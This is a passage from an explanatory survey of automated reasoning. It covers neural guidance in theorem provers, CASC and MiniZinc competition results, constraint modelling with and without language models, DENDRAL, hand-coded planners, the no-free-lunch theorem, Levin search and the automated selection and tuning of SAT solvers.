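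They suspect that the networks mainly learn to handle the way each collection encodes its problems. Isabelle's export and Mizar's, for example, express the types of objects differently. This is plausible but unconfirmed, since a close look at individual problems revealed no single dominant cause. Whatever the cause, the networks had not learned how to search for proofs in general. Training one network on all four collections took 17 days and largely solved the problem. That network achieved 95% to 101% of the specialised networks' performance, though this doesn't show that it would work on a fifth collection.

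Networks also add less to a prover that already has many strategies. Chvalovský and colleagues ran a Spider-style search for 20 days with networks and for 20 days without. The ordinary strategies covered 12,720 TPTP problems, and both kinds together covered 13,247, a gain of only 4.1%. The main benefit was speed. With about 12 seconds per problem, the combined schedule solved 76.1% of the library, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary one. (The networks had trained on this library, so the gains on new problems may be smaller.)

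Learned guidance could compensate for the missing term ordering. A network raised the unrestricted version of Vampire from 40.4% to 61.3%, above the default strategy, but a network combined with the usual restrictions reached 70.3%.

### The CASC competition

CASC ranks provers by how many problems they solve with an acceptable proof. Provers must run automatically, and entrants can't change a prover's settings between problems in a division. The table shows some of the 2025 results published by TPTP. In the unit equality division, every clause is a single equation or the negation of one, as in the Robbins problem.

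| Prover | First-order theorems (of 500) | Unit equality (of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Vampire 5.0 | 455 | 263 |
| Vampire 4.9, from the previous year | 466 | 258 |
| iProver | 367 | 205 |
| E | 364 | 222 |
| Twee | Not entered | 258 |
| Prover9, from 2009 | 119 | Not entered |

Prover9, a descendant of EQP, competes every year as a fixed benchmark. It uses only one of the eight available cores, which accounts for some of the gap. In 2025 Vampire won all eight divisions, which no prover had done before, according to TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025). Some margins were narrow. In a division of 1,000 problems from Isabelle, Vampire 5.0 solved 434 and E solved 429, including 36 that no other prover solved.

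Vampire won every division again on 27 July 2026 (TU Wien Informatics, *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI*, 2026), this time with a schedule that included neural clause selection. In a log of one problem published by TPTP (2026), Vampire started seven strategies at once, three of them guided by neural networks. The other four had instruction limits about a thousandth as large, and all four stopped without solving the problem within a twentieth of a second, which made room for more strategies.

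Before the contest, the organisers rewrite each problem without changing its meaning. Sutcliffe (2026) explains in *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)* that they remove comments, shuffle the formulas, swap the two sides of some equations and make similar changes, so that no prover gains or loses from the way TPTP presents a problem. The order of the formulas can affect which clause counts as oldest and which of two equally heavy clauses comes first, so a schedule tuned on the original files might rely on a lucky order. Vampire's developers have responded by having strategies shuffle the input themselves, so that one unlucky order doesn't spoil every attempt.

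However, shuffling doesn't make familiar problems new. Bártek and colleagues argue that CASC needs a substantial number of unseen problems each year to avoid becoming mainly a test of memory, since one schedule can cover nearly every TPTP problem that Vampire is known to solve. The organisers try to make half the problems in each category new, but there often aren't enough suitable ones. In the 2025 first-order division, only 43 of the 500 problems were new. Vampire 5.0 solved 33 of these, or 77%, compared with 92% of the others. The gap could reflect tuning to the library, but the new problems may also have been harder.

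## Constraint programming and the choice of model

The organisers of CASC shuffle formulas so that no prover gains from the way a problem is written. In constraint programming, which people use for timetables, factory schedules and similar problems, the way a problem is described often matters more than the choice of solver. Two correct descriptions of the same problem can differ in solving time by a factor of ten or more, and experts spend much of their effort finding a good one.

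A *constraint satisfaction problem* consists of variables, a finite *domain* of possible values for each variable, and constraints, each specifying which combinations of values some of the variables may take. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and satisfies every constraint. Many problems also have an objective, such as finishing as early as possible. The written description of a problem is called a *model*. Freuder (2007), in *Holy Grail Redux*, restated an ideal from ten years earlier: "The user states a problem; the computer solves it."

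### Propagation and global constraints

A constraint solver alternates between guessing and *propagation*, which removes values that can't be part of a solution. Suppose *x*, *y* and *z* each have the domain {1, 2, 3}, with the constraints *x* < *y* and *y* < *z*. The first constraint removes 3 from *x* and 1 from *y*. The second removes 3 from *y*, which leaves *y* = 2, and then removes 1 and 2 from *z*. The first constraint now removes 2 from *x*, so propagation alone has found the only solution, *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and *z* = 3.

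A constraint between two variables is *arc-consistent* if every value left in either domain has a compatible value in the other. The solver applies its constraints until the domains stop changing, then guesses a value for some variable and applies the constraints again. If a domain becomes empty, the solver backtracks.

An arc-consistency check tests each constraint separately, so it can miss obvious contradictions. If *x*, *y* and *z* each have the domain {1, 2} and must all differ, each of the constraints *x* ≠ *y*, *y* ≠ *z* and *x* ≠ *z* is arc-consistent, because whichever value one variable takes, the other can take the remaining value. But the constraints can't all be satisfied, because three variables would need three different values.

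A *global constraint* covers many variables at once and has its own propagation algorithm. The best known is *alldifferent*, which detects this contradiction immediately. It can also rule out values when a solution exists. If *z* can be 1, 2 or 3, alldifferent removes 1 and 2 because *x* and *y* must take those two values. In 1994 Jean-Charles Régin published an efficient algorithm that removes every such value, so a solver that uses it can refute the pigeonhole problem without search.

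Other global constraints describe a tour that visits every place once, or tasks that share a limited resource. People designed the algorithm behind each one, and a solver usually benefits from it only if the modeller recognises the pattern in the problem and uses the matching constraint.

### Lazy clause generation

Traditional constraint solvers kept no record of why a guess had failed. *Lazy clause generation*, which Olga Ohrimenko, Peter Stuckey and Michael Codish introduced in 2007, combines propagation with the clause learning of SAT solvers. It treats statements such as "*a* ≥ 5" as true-or-false variables, and whenever a constraint removes a value, it supplies a clause explaining why.

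Suppose job B can't start until job A, which takes three hours, has finished. If the solver guesses that A starts at hour 5 or later, the constraint concludes that B starts at hour 8 or later, and supplies this clause:

```
¬(a ≥ 5) ∨ (b ≥ 8)
```

When the search reaches a contradiction, the solver traces it back through these clauses and learns a new one, as a SAT solver would. The method is "lazy" because it creates each clause only when propagation needs it. If the jobs can start at any minute of a week, this one constraint stands for about 10,000 clauses, most of which the search would never use. The solvers Chuffed and CP-SAT (part of Google's OR-Tools) combine propagation and learning this way.

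### Three descriptions of eight queens

MiniZinc is a modelling language that works with many different solvers. The user writes a model once, without fixing quantities such as the number of jobs, and puts their values in a separate data file. A compiler combines the two into a simpler language called FlatZinc, using each solver's own definitions of the global constraints, as MiniZinc (2026) explains for its annual competition. If a solver has an algorithm for alldifferent, the compiler can pass it that constraint whole; otherwise, the compiler replaces the constraint with simpler ones.

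The compiler doesn't choose the variables, though, and that choice can matter a great deal. In the eight queens puzzle, the task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. Here are three ways to describe a position:

| Description | Possible assignments |
|---|---|
| A yes-or-no variable for each of the 64 squares | 2⁶⁴ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| A column number for the queen in each row | 8⁸ = 16,777,216 |
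| The same, with all columns different | 8! = 40,320 |

The second description can't even express a position with two queens in one row, so the model needs no constraint to forbid it. The third also takes account of the columns, which leaves only the diagonals to check. Squares on the same diagonal have either the same sum or the same difference of column and row numbers, so the whole puzzle takes three alldifferent constraints. Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, give a MiniZinc model of this kind, which looks roughly like this:

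```
include "globals.mzn";
int: n;
array[1..n] of var 1..n: col;     % col[r] = column of the queen in row r
constraint all_different(col);
constraint all_different([col[r] + r | r in 1..n]);
constraint all_different([col[r] - r | r in 1..n]);
solve satisfy;
```

The data file contains only `n = 8;`. Writing out the three constraints for each pair of queens would take 84 inequalities for eight queens and 14,850 for a hundred.

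All three descriptions have the same 92 solutions. The number of assignments is only a rough guide to solving time, because a solver never tries them all.

### What an expert modeller adds

The mirror image of a solution to eight queens is also a solution. Restricting the first queen to columns 1 to 4 keeps one solution from each mirrored pair and halves the search space. This is *symmetry breaking*, which tools for SAT solvers do automatically. The most common general method puts the variables in a fixed order and accepts an assignment only if it comes first in dictionary order among its symmetric versions.

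Breaking every symmetry this way takes one constraint per symmetry, which is far too many if 20 workers are interchangeable, so modellers often break only some of them. *Faster Symmetry Breaking Constraints for Abstract Structures* (2025) reports that a weaker set of constraints, which leaves more symmetries in place, greatly improved performance in practice.

An *implied constraint* follows from the others, so it removes no solutions, but it can help the solver detect a dead end earlier. Suppose a model selects 10 objects from a collection and has a yes-or-no variable for every pair of objects, true exactly when both are selected. Exactly 45 of those variables must then be true. Adding this as a constraint lets the solver reject a partial selection if fewer than 45 of the variables can still be true.

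Modellers can also link two descriptions of the same problem, which is known as *channelling*. For the queens, a second array could give the row of the queen in each column. The constraint `inverse(col, row)` keeps the arrays consistent, so ruling out a square in one also rules it out in the other. Each further constraint can then use whichever array suits it.

Finally, a *search annotation* tells the solver what to guess first:

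```
solve :: int_search(col, first_fail, indomain_min, complete) satisfy;
```

With this annotation, the solver picks the row with the fewest columns left and tries the lowest-numbered of those columns. The annotation is the only addition that is openly search guidance. The others are formally part of the problem specification, although the modeller adds them only to speed up the search.

### Prescribed and free search in the MiniZinc Challenge

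Every model in the MiniZinc Challenge, the annual competition, includes a search annotation. Under the rules published by MiniZinc (2026), solvers in the fixed category must follow it, while those in the free category may ignore it. Both categories allow one processor core and 20 minutes for each of 100 problem instances. MiniZinc (2026) lists these winners, announced on 23 July:

| Medal | Fixed search | Free search | Several cores | Open to portfolios | Local search |
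|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | CP-SAT | CP-SAT | CP-SAT | CP-SAT | QiuQi-MIXSolver |
| Silver | Pumpkin | PicatSAT | PicatSAT | Parasol | CP-SAT's local search version |
| Bronze | Choco with lazy clause generation | Pumpkin | Choco without it | CUFE | Yuck |

CP-SAT won both fixed search, which follows the modeller's search order, and free search, which need not. PicatSAT, which translates the model into SAT, took silver in free search but no medal in fixed search. Pumpkin came second in fixed search and third in free search, and the version of Choco with lazy clause generation won a medal only in fixed search. These rankings compare solvers with one another, so they don't show how much time any one solver saved by ignoring the modeller's order. In free search, Chuffed, which the organisers ran but which was ineligible for a prize, alternates between the modeller's order and activity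 scores like those in SAT solvers.

Even with free search, solvers rely on the constraints the modeller chose. Of the 20 models in the 2026 challenge, 18 used global constraints and six contained implied or symmetry-breaking constraints. The organisers selected only instances that at least one participant could solve in a reasonable time, so the results are weak evidence of how often solvers fail on problems in general.

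### How much the model changes the solving time

Measuring the effect of the model alone requires keeping the solver, the computer and the test instances the same. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency*, Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues (2026) did this with CP-SAT on a single core. For each of eight standard problems, they started from a working model and had a language model propose 100 rewrites per run. A program timed each rewrite and checked its answers against the original model's. The table shows the largest speed-up on unseen instances for six of the problems.

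| Problem | Best speed-up | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Covering arrays (test plans that include every combination of a few settings) | 250.7 times | Fixes the start of the array and numbers the combinations |
| Vessel loading (placing containers on a deck) | 11.8 times | Yes-or-no variables for relative position and rotation |
| Tail assignment (aircraft to flights) | 11.5 times | A yes-or-no variable for each feasible connection between flights |
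| Car sequencing (order of cars on an assembly line) | 5.8 times | A yes-or-no variable for each type of car at each position |
| Social golfers (groups in which no pair meets twice) | 1.7 times | Fixes some assignments to break symmetry |
| Balanced block designs | 1.2 times | An equivalent grid formulation |

These are the best of 30 runs per problem. Of the 240 runs, 96 produced no improvement, and the 250-fold gain came from a single run. The model behind that gain isn't strictly equivalent to the original, because it restricts which solutions the solver can return. The gains of more than tenfold in vessel loading and tail assignment came from more ordinary changes of variables.

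All 29 of the faster models for car sequencing used a grid of yes-or-no variables, much like the 64 squares of the chessboard. This doesn't fit very well with the usual advice, given in *When Words Change the Model* (2025), that a good model has few variables, uses global constraints and breaks symmetries. The grid probably helps because CP-SAT uses yes-or-no variables internally, and a grid gives it more of them to learn about.

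Symmetry breaking seems to have hurt performance on the block designs. About 79% of the proposed models required the columns of a grid to be in dictionary order. Some grids had 2,744 columns, so enforcing this order may have taken more time than it saved. Only 19 of 3,000 proposed models solved all the training instances correctly within the time limit.

### Choosing a model automatically

If the best model is hard to predict, a program could generate many models and compare them. The language Essence lets users describe a problem with sets, functions and other abstract objects, without deciding how to represent them. A tool called Conjure then chooses the representations. For example, it can represent a set of three rooms out of ten as ten yes-or-no variables or as three room numbers in increasing order. A problem with four such choices, each with two options, has 16 possible models.

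Generating models proved easier than choosing between them, and *Conjure Revisited* (2011) left the choice for future work. The best representation can also depend on which extra constraints are added to the model, as *Towards Portfolios of Streamlined Constraint Models* (2020) found for a problem of spreading university courses over several terms.

Those extra constraints were *streamliners*, which Carla Gomes and Meinolf Sellmann introduced in 2004. A streamliner confines the search to a small, promising part of the space. *Generating Streamlining Constraints with Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a streamliner, unlike an implied constraint, may remove every solution. If a search with a streamliner fails, the original problem may therefore still have a solution. Programs can build streamliners from elementary constraints and test them on many generated instances, and language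 models can write them too.

In the CP-SAT experiments, rewriting the whole model worked better than using streamliners from a language model. The average speed-up was 2.26 times with the best rewriting method and 1.02 times with the streamliners. The comparison put the streamliners at some disadvantage, because Michailidis and colleagues allowed only one model per run, while the original streamlining method races its three best streamlined models against the unchanged one.

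In *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*, Voboril and Szeider (2026) had an agent based on GPT 5.6 Sol rewrite models of 15 optimization problems, and tested the results with the Chuffed solver. The agent received each model with three small instances and took six to ten minutes to return a new version. In 68.5% of 1,500 comparisons, the new model led to a better solution within 60 seconds. The original models had no symmetry-breaking constraints, which left more room for improvement than an expert's model would. The agent made no improvement on one knapsack problem, where the original model was already in a standard form.

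Most of the benefit apparently came from testing the models. When Voboril and Szeider asked for five separate rewrites and kept the one that did best on the training instances, that rewrite beat the original on 101 of 150 test instances, while the agent averaged 102.8.

One of their examples shows why testing is necessary. The task was to choose a fixed number of objects that differ as much as possible. The model had a variable for each pair, as in the example of 45 pairs above. The agent deleted the constraint that makes a pair's variable true when both objects are selected, arguing that the solver would make it true anyway because that improves the score. This holds for an optimal solution, but a solver that runs out of time returns the best solution so far, and some of its pair variables may still be false. The reported score was then too low, and the check against the original model caught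 the error. The agent later made the idea work by adding the implied constraint on the number of pairs.

### Models written from plain English

Rewriting starts from a correct model, which can expose such mistakes, but a user with only an English description has no such model. *CP-Model-Zoo* (2025) reports syntax errors and a missing constraint in the MiniZinc that chatbots wrote for a toy puzzle, and proposes retrieving an existing model from a database instead.

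Systematic tests gave better results, though these depended on the modelling language. *DCP-Bench-Open* (Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns, 2025) tested how well language models write constraint models for 164 problems. The table shows the share GPT-5.1 solved correctly, first with a single attempt and then with ten attempts, a majority vote and up to ten rounds of self-checking.

| Language | One attempt | Ten attempts and self-checking |
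|---|---|---|
| MiniZinc | 37.8% | 73.2% |
| OR-Tools (Python) | 68.9% | 88.4% |
| CPMpy (Python) | 70.1% | 90.2% |

The Python libraries probably did better because language models were trained on far more Python than MiniZinc. Repeated attempts mostly eliminated code that didn't run. In the best test, which reached 91%, 13 of the 15 remaining failures were constraint models that ran but gave a wrong answer or wrongly reported that there was no solution.

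A correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct model either. For 23 problems, Michailidis, Tsouros and Guns had data files that they did not show to the language models. With a single attempt, GPT-5.1 solved the example it had seen for 18 of these problems, but it solved all the data files for only 14. It had probably written details of the example, such as the size of an array, into some of its constraint models. A person who did this in a model for one week's timetable might not notice the error until they used the model for the next week.

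Language models are also poor at finding such errors by rereading. When Song and Cohen asked five language models to review correct reference models, the language models reported nonexistent faults in 28% to 73% of cases. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that language models broke 11.8% of their own correct specifications when reviewing and revising them. This figure covers logic and planning problems as well as MiniZinc.

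Their alternative uses fixed checks to find faults. For example, if a model has no solution, a program removes groups of constraints to find which ones conflict. The method accepts a revision only if the checks find less wrong with the model than before. It broke only 1.3% of the correct specifications, and it raised Sonnet 4.6's accuracy in MiniZinc from 61.6% to 79.7% on one benchmark and from 40.4% to 57.1% on another. But the checks can easily miss an omitted constraint, because the model still runs and nothing conflicts. The same weakness affects machine-written PDDL.

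Industrial problems are harder still. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on six scheduling problems for IBM's solver CP Optimizer. Only 14.8% of the scripts worked when a language model wrote them directly, compared with 59.3% when the system used several agents and a tool for looking up the solver's documentation.

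On the four simpler problems, the formulation was nearly always right once the researchers had corrected mistakes in the code. The largest problem was an automated warehouse with two vehicles, two picking robots and a small buffer between them. An expert's model for it has 3,382 variables and 3,920 constraints. None of the 27 generated scripts solved it, and correcting the code made only a few of them work, because most of the formulations were wrong too. Stronger language models might well do better.

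## Domain knowledge written by people

An expert's constraint model often works well because of what the expert already knows about the problem. Starting in the late 1960s, many researchers concluded more broadly from such cases that programs perform well mainly because of the specific knowledge people give them, and that general search matters much less. Their first major example was DENDRAL, a chemistry program that Edward Feigenbaum, Bruce Buchanan and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg developed with colleagues at Stanford.

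### DENDRAL's specialists

DENDRAL works out the structure of an unknown molecule from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks a sample apart with an electron beam and records how common fragments of each mass are. The general part of DENDRAL has two programs. The first lists every chemically plausible arrangement of the atoms. The second predicts the spectrum each arrangement would produce and compares it with the measured one. Together they can attempt any molecule without rings.

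Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg explain in *On Generality and Problem Solving* (1970) that, in practice, the first program produced too many candidates and the second took too long to test them. For example, 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom can form more than 14 million structures. The developers also tried using the second program to reject partly built structures, but this failed because the tests were slow and the theory behind them was most informative about the ends of a molecule, whereas the first program started in the middle.

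Rules for particular chemical families made DENDRAL effective. For amines, which contain nitrogen, it had a list of 31 possible central pieces and a set of tests for each. It discarded the pieces that didn't fit the spectrum and built candidate structures only around the rest. When it also had data from a second instrument, the rules often left a single structure, so no search was needed. Feigenbaum and colleagues estimated that specialized methods could be up to 30,000 times faster than the most general ones. DENDRAL performed at an expert level in some families, even compared with the best chemists, but at a novice level or worse in most of chemistry.

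Their argument for specialization has three premises:

- The number of candidates grows exponentially as problems get larger, and general heuristics can't keep up.
- Every specific fact about a problem is something a search can exploit, so a method gains power as it becomes less general.
- People, the best general problem solvers known, are weak outside their specialties. A chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra.

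If so, a program can be both broad and good only if it contains many specialists and a "big switch" that selects the right one. Feigenbaum and colleagues compromised by having the switch fall back on the general programs when no specialist is available. In 1987 Douglas Lenat and Feigenbaum generalized the argument as the *knowledge principle*, the claim that a program performs a complex task well primarily because of its specific knowledge of the task. They added that a program needs broad knowledge to fall back on when something unexpected happens.

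DENDRAL is good evidence that knowledge can matter enormously, because the same program ran with and without it. But the general method in this comparison did little more than list candidates, so the result doesn't show that every general method would do as badly. People also didn't have to write all the special rules, because another program derived rules for several families, including alcohols and amines, from the general theory of mass spectrometry. That program worked only for one broad class of molecules.

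### The cost of building specialists

The obvious objection to specialist programs is that somebody has to build a new one for every domain. In *A Review of Knowledge Based Problem Solving*, Stefik and Martin (1977) wrote that general programs had not progressed beyond toy problems, while knowledge-rich programs had achieved impressive results in their own areas but had not been extended to others. One reason was that developers had stored the knowledge in ways that suited only one task.

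General solvers have since become much stronger. EQP settled the Robbins problem although nobody had written a specialized solver for Robbins algebras, and planners now compute useful heuristics from a problem description. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count software that can solve previously unseen planning problems among the field's main achievements. This progress undermines the first premise, at least for problems whose structure the general heuristics can exploit. It does not settle how much a general planner gains from human advice as well.

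### Control rules in TLPlan

TLPlan searches forward from the start state, and people give it rules about which sequences of states to avoid. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, illustrate this with the blocks world. A *good tower* is one in which no block has to move to reach the goal. The first rule protects these towers:

```
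always, for every clear block x:
    if x is the top of a good tower, then in the next state
        x is still clear, or
        a block y is on x, and y is the top of a good tower
```

A robot that follows this rule never takes a good tower apart or covers it with a block that doesn't belong there. Two further rules say:

- Never put a block on a bad tower, since that tower will have to come apart.
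- Don't pick up a block from the table until the block it belongs on is the top of a good tower.

These rules solve the Sussman anomaly, where C starts on A and the goal is to have A on B and B on C, with almost no search. The robot can't pick up B from the table yet, because C is on top of a bad tower. It can only pick up C, which it has to put on the table because A and B both still have to move. C is now a good tower by itself, so the robot can put B on it, and then A on B. The only other moves the rules allow are to put B or A back on the table after picking it up, which returns to an earlier state.

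TLPlan checks the rules as it builds a plan. In each state, it works out what the rules require of the next state, and it abandons any plan that violates them. With all three rules, it solved problems with 100 blocks in about eight minutes, without backtracking. The plans were at most twice as long as necessary. The domain-independent planners that Bacchus and Kabanza tested could handle only 11 or 12 blocks. The rules also helped when TLPlan searched for the shortest plan, raising the practical limit from about six blocks to 18.

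The gain is large, but the three rules are nearly a complete method for stacking blocks, so a person had already solved much of the problem. Other domains need longer rules, and those for delivering packages by truck and plane take up about three pages. A mistaken rule can't make TLPlan return an incorrect plan, but it can make TLPlan discard every correct one.

### Task decomposition in SHOP2

A *hierarchical task network* planner receives a task to perform instead of a goal to reach. People write *methods*, which break tasks into smaller ones, until only actions remain. Nau, Au and colleagues (2011), in *SHOP2*, use the example of transporting two packages, with two trucks waiting at home. Their planner can break the task down like this:

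```
transport packages 1 and 2
    transport package 1
        send truck 1 to package 1
            reserve truck 1
            drive truck 1 to package 1
        load package 1
        drive truck 1 to the destination
        return truck 1
    transport package 2
        (the same steps with truck 2)
```

The method for transporting a package requires an available truck. SHOP2 reserves truck 1 before it breaks down the second transport task, so it then has to choose truck 2. It can check which trucks are available because it plans actions in the order the robot or driver will carry them out, so it always has a complete description of the current state. If a choice doesn't lead to a valid plan, SHOP2 backtracks and tries another truck or method.

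TLPlan can try anything its control rules don't forbid, while SHOP2 can try only what its methods describe. A missing control rule may therefore make TLPlan search longer, whereas a missing method may cause SHOP2 to miss the only solution. Both engines are domain-independent, but SHOP2 can't plan for a new kind of task until somebody has written methods for it.

Methods suit work that already has standard procedures. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (2020) lists uses of SHOP2 in air operations, cyber security and planning biology experiments. The same style of planning helped Bridge Baron win the 1997 world computer bridge championship.

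### The 2002 planning competition

The International Planning Competition of 2002 tested three planners with handwritten knowledge and eleven fully automatic ones. Its domains included deliveries, satellites and planetary rovers, and some versions added fuel, time or other quantities. Long and Fox (2011), in *The 3rd International Planning Competition*, give these results for all three hand-coded planners and the three automatic ones that solved the most problems:

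| Planner | Handwritten knowledge | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHOP2 | Methods | 904 | 899 |
| TLPlan | Control rules | 894 | 894 |
| TALplanner | Control rules | 610 | 610 |
| LPG | None | 428 | 372 |
| MIPS | None | 508 | 331 |
| FF | None | 284 | 237 |

The totals exaggerate the difference, because the organisers offered 904 problems to the hand-coded planners and only 508 to the automatic ones. The extra problems were larger, and Long and Fox describe them as beyond any automatic planner. But FF attempted 76 of them and solved 70, and the table does not include these results.

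Handwritten knowledge clearly made planners faster. TLPlan was consistently faster than FF wherever both competed, and it was far faster than LPG on problems involving time, although the comparison used the version of LPG tuned for plan quality, which put LPG at a disadvantage. Why the knowledge helped so much is less clear. Long and Fox note that in several of the simpler domains, TLPlan's usual rules seem to exclude only states that a heuristic like FF's would exclude anyway. Checking a rule may take less time than computing a heuristic for every state.

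The hand-coded planners had no consistent advantage in plan quality. LPG's plans were better than TLPlan's in one group of timed problems, and several other comparisons found no significant difference. The hand-coded planners did much better on a set of satellite problems where the stated goals were trivial and the score depended on how much data the satellites collected. FF met the goals without collecting any data, while the hand-coded planners used methods and rules that people had written with the score in mind.

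The organisers had also hoped to measure how much work the handwritten knowledge took, but found no useful way to do so. Teams had about two months to study unfamiliar domains and to write and test knowledge for them. At least one competitor said that less time would have made the results significantly worse. Speed comparisons leave this work out, so they can't show whether the knowledge was worth writing for a user with only a few problems to solve.

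Writing domain descriptions by hand also introduces errors. In the 2000 competition, the judges disqualified SHOP2's predecessor from two domains because its developers had described them incorrectly. The developers later wrote a program to translate the official PDDL actions, so that they only had to add the advice. Methods are sometimes easier to write than PDDL, however. Nau and colleagues found one complicated transport domain fairly easy to describe with methods, but needed several months to express it in PDDL.

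### The no-free-lunch theorem

A theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 seems to settle the argument in favour of specialists. It concerns search algorithms that look for a good value of an unknown function *f* by evaluating it at one point after another, never repeating a point. The set of points and the set of possible values are both finite. For any two such algorithms *A* and *B*, any number of evaluations *m*, and any sequence *d* of *m* observed values,

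```
Σ P(d | f, m, A)  =  Σ P(d | f, m, B)
f                    f
```

where each sum covers every possible function. So if every function is equally likely, all algorithms perform equally well on average, however we score the values they find.

Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, which gives eight possible arrangements. Whatever order we open the boxes in, we find our first prize in the first box we open in four arrangements, in the second in two and in the third in one. The remaining arrangement has no prize. Choosing the next box based on what was in the previous one doesn't help, because we can't infer what is in one box from what is in another.

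The averaging assumption is very unlike how people use solvers. If a candidate solution is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, and so 2^(2¹⁰⁰) ways to label each one right or wrong. Problem files of 10,000 characters, at eight bits per character, can describe at most 2^80,000 of these labelings. Nearly all the others are random lists that nobody could write down. A solver could do better than blind search on every problem that fits in such a file and still have the same average, because it would do worse on problems that nobody will ever pose.

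In 2001, Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley showed that the theorem holds for a set of equally likely functions exactly when shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. Problems with shared structure usually don't form such a set. In the delivery domain, for example, neighbouring states tend to be at similar distances from the goal, and shuffling the distances would destroy that pattern.

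The theorem also assumes that an algorithm learns about a problem only by trying candidates. But planners read the preconditions and effects of actions, and a SAT solver can use one conflict to rule out a huge number of assignments it has never tried. The theorem supports Newell and Simon's point that search needs some pattern to exploit. Many domains can share a pattern, though, so the theorem doesn't show that each domain needs its own specialized algorithm.

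### Levin's universal search

In 1973, Leonid Levin described a search method that needs no domain knowledge at all. It applies to any problem for which a program can check a proposed solution. The method runs all possible programs side by side, giving more time to shorter ones, and checks whatever they produce:

1. In round *i*, run every program of length *L* up to *i* bits for 2^(*i* − *L*) steps.
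2. If a program's output passes the check, stop.
3. Otherwise, go on to round *i* + 1.

If the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, round *i* takes at most 2^*i* steps. If some program of *L* bits finds and checks a solution in *t* steps, Levin's method finds a solution in fewer than 4 × 2^*L* × *t* steps, ignoring the work of switching between programs. The factor 4 × 2^*L* depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. The method is therefore optimal in the sense that no algorithm for such problems can be faster by more than a constant factor.

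The difficulty is the size of the constant. For a program of 100 bits, 2^*L* is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If that program solves the problem in a microsecond, Levin's method could take 40 quadrillion years, even without the extra factor of 4. A length of 100 bits is about 12 characters of ordinary text, much less than any planner or SAT solver needs.

Domain knowledge can reduce the factor. Suppose a person supplies a library of routines that shortens the same program to 20 bits. The factor falls to about a million, and the search takes about a second. Each bit removed halves the search time, but a library shortens the program only if it suits the problem. A library for analysing mass spectra would do little to shorten a program for scheduling trucks.

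## Selecting, tuning and generating heuristics by machine

Levin's method tries every possible program, starting with the shortest. In practice, researchers start from human-written programs and have a machine choose among them, adjust their settings or rewrite their code.

### Choosing a solver for each problem

In 1976 John Rice described the *algorithm selection problem*, which is to find a rule that picks a good algorithm for each problem when several are available for the same task. The rule has to use *features*, properties that a program can calculate quickly from the problem description, because comparing running times would require running every algorithm first.

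Suppose solver A takes 10 seconds on circuit formulas and 1,000 on timetabling formulas, and solver B is the other way round. If both kinds are equally common, each solver averages 505 seconds. A rule that picks the right solver for 90% of formulas averages 109 seconds without changing either solver.

SATzilla, by Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown, applies this idea to SAT:

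1. It runs one or two solvers briefly, in case the formula is easy.
2. It calculates several dozen features, such as the ratio of clauses to variables and the results of short trial searches.
3. For each solver, a statistical model fitted to past running times predicts how long the solver will take on a formula with those features. SATzilla runs the one with the lowest prediction.

In the 2007 SAT Competition it won three gold medals, a silver and a bronze, using solvers that other people had written.

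Selection helps only if different solvers are good at different problems, which is still true of SAT solvers. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, compared the overall competition winners of the last four years on 189 families of formulas, each with a common origin. Each winner was the best of the four on between 17% and 32% of the families. But a selector can't solve a problem that none of its solvers can solve. If they all rely on resolution, it will fail on large pigeonhole formulas whichever one it picks.

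### Tuning the settings

A solver's behavior can also vary greatly with its settings, and *algorithm configuration* programs search for good settings automatically. ParamILS changes one setting at a time and keeps improvements, with occasional random jumps. SMAC fits a statistical model of how settings affect running time, then tries settings that look promising.

An early success came in 2007 with the solver Spear, whose 26 parameters can be set in about 8 × 10¹⁷ ways. Tuning them made Spear about 4.5 times faster on a set of hardware problems and 500 times faster on a set of software problems.

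In *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models*, Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) used SMAC to tune Kissat separately for 11 sets of formulas. They measured performance with PAR-2, a standard score that averages the time per formula and counts an unsolved formula as twice the time limit. For Zamkeller, a puzzle about ordering whole numbers, tuning cut the score from 2,219 seconds to 488. Nearly all of this improvement came from stopping Kissat from simplifying the formula.

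Yet simplification was one of the main improvements to SAT solvers after 2001, so turning it off would be a poor default. Any single default gives up part of what each family could gain from its own settings. Even tuning for one family doesn't always help much. On formulas about the safety of hash tables, it only reduced Kissat's score from 457 to 455.

### Rewriting parts of a solver

A language model can write new heuristics, while tuning can only choose among options that a developer has already provided. Sun and colleagues reorganized the older solver MiniSat so that seven of its heuristics were separate functions. Their system, AutoModSAT, used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite these functions and kept changes that lowered the PAR-2 score. It could make up to 50 requests for new code per set. The table shows scores for six of the sets, where lower is better.

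| Formulas | Starting solver | Kissat | Kissat, tuned | AutoModSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register allocation | 7,149 | 8,501 | 6,303 | 1,178 |
| Hamilton circuits | 581 | 457 | 295 | 133 |
| Circuit equivalence | 830 | 627 | 419 | 375 |
| Hash tables | 83 | 457 | 455 | 61 |
| Social golfers | 7,883 | 7,564 | 7,499 | 7,254 |
| Zamkeller | 3,473 | 2,219 | 488 | 2,053 |

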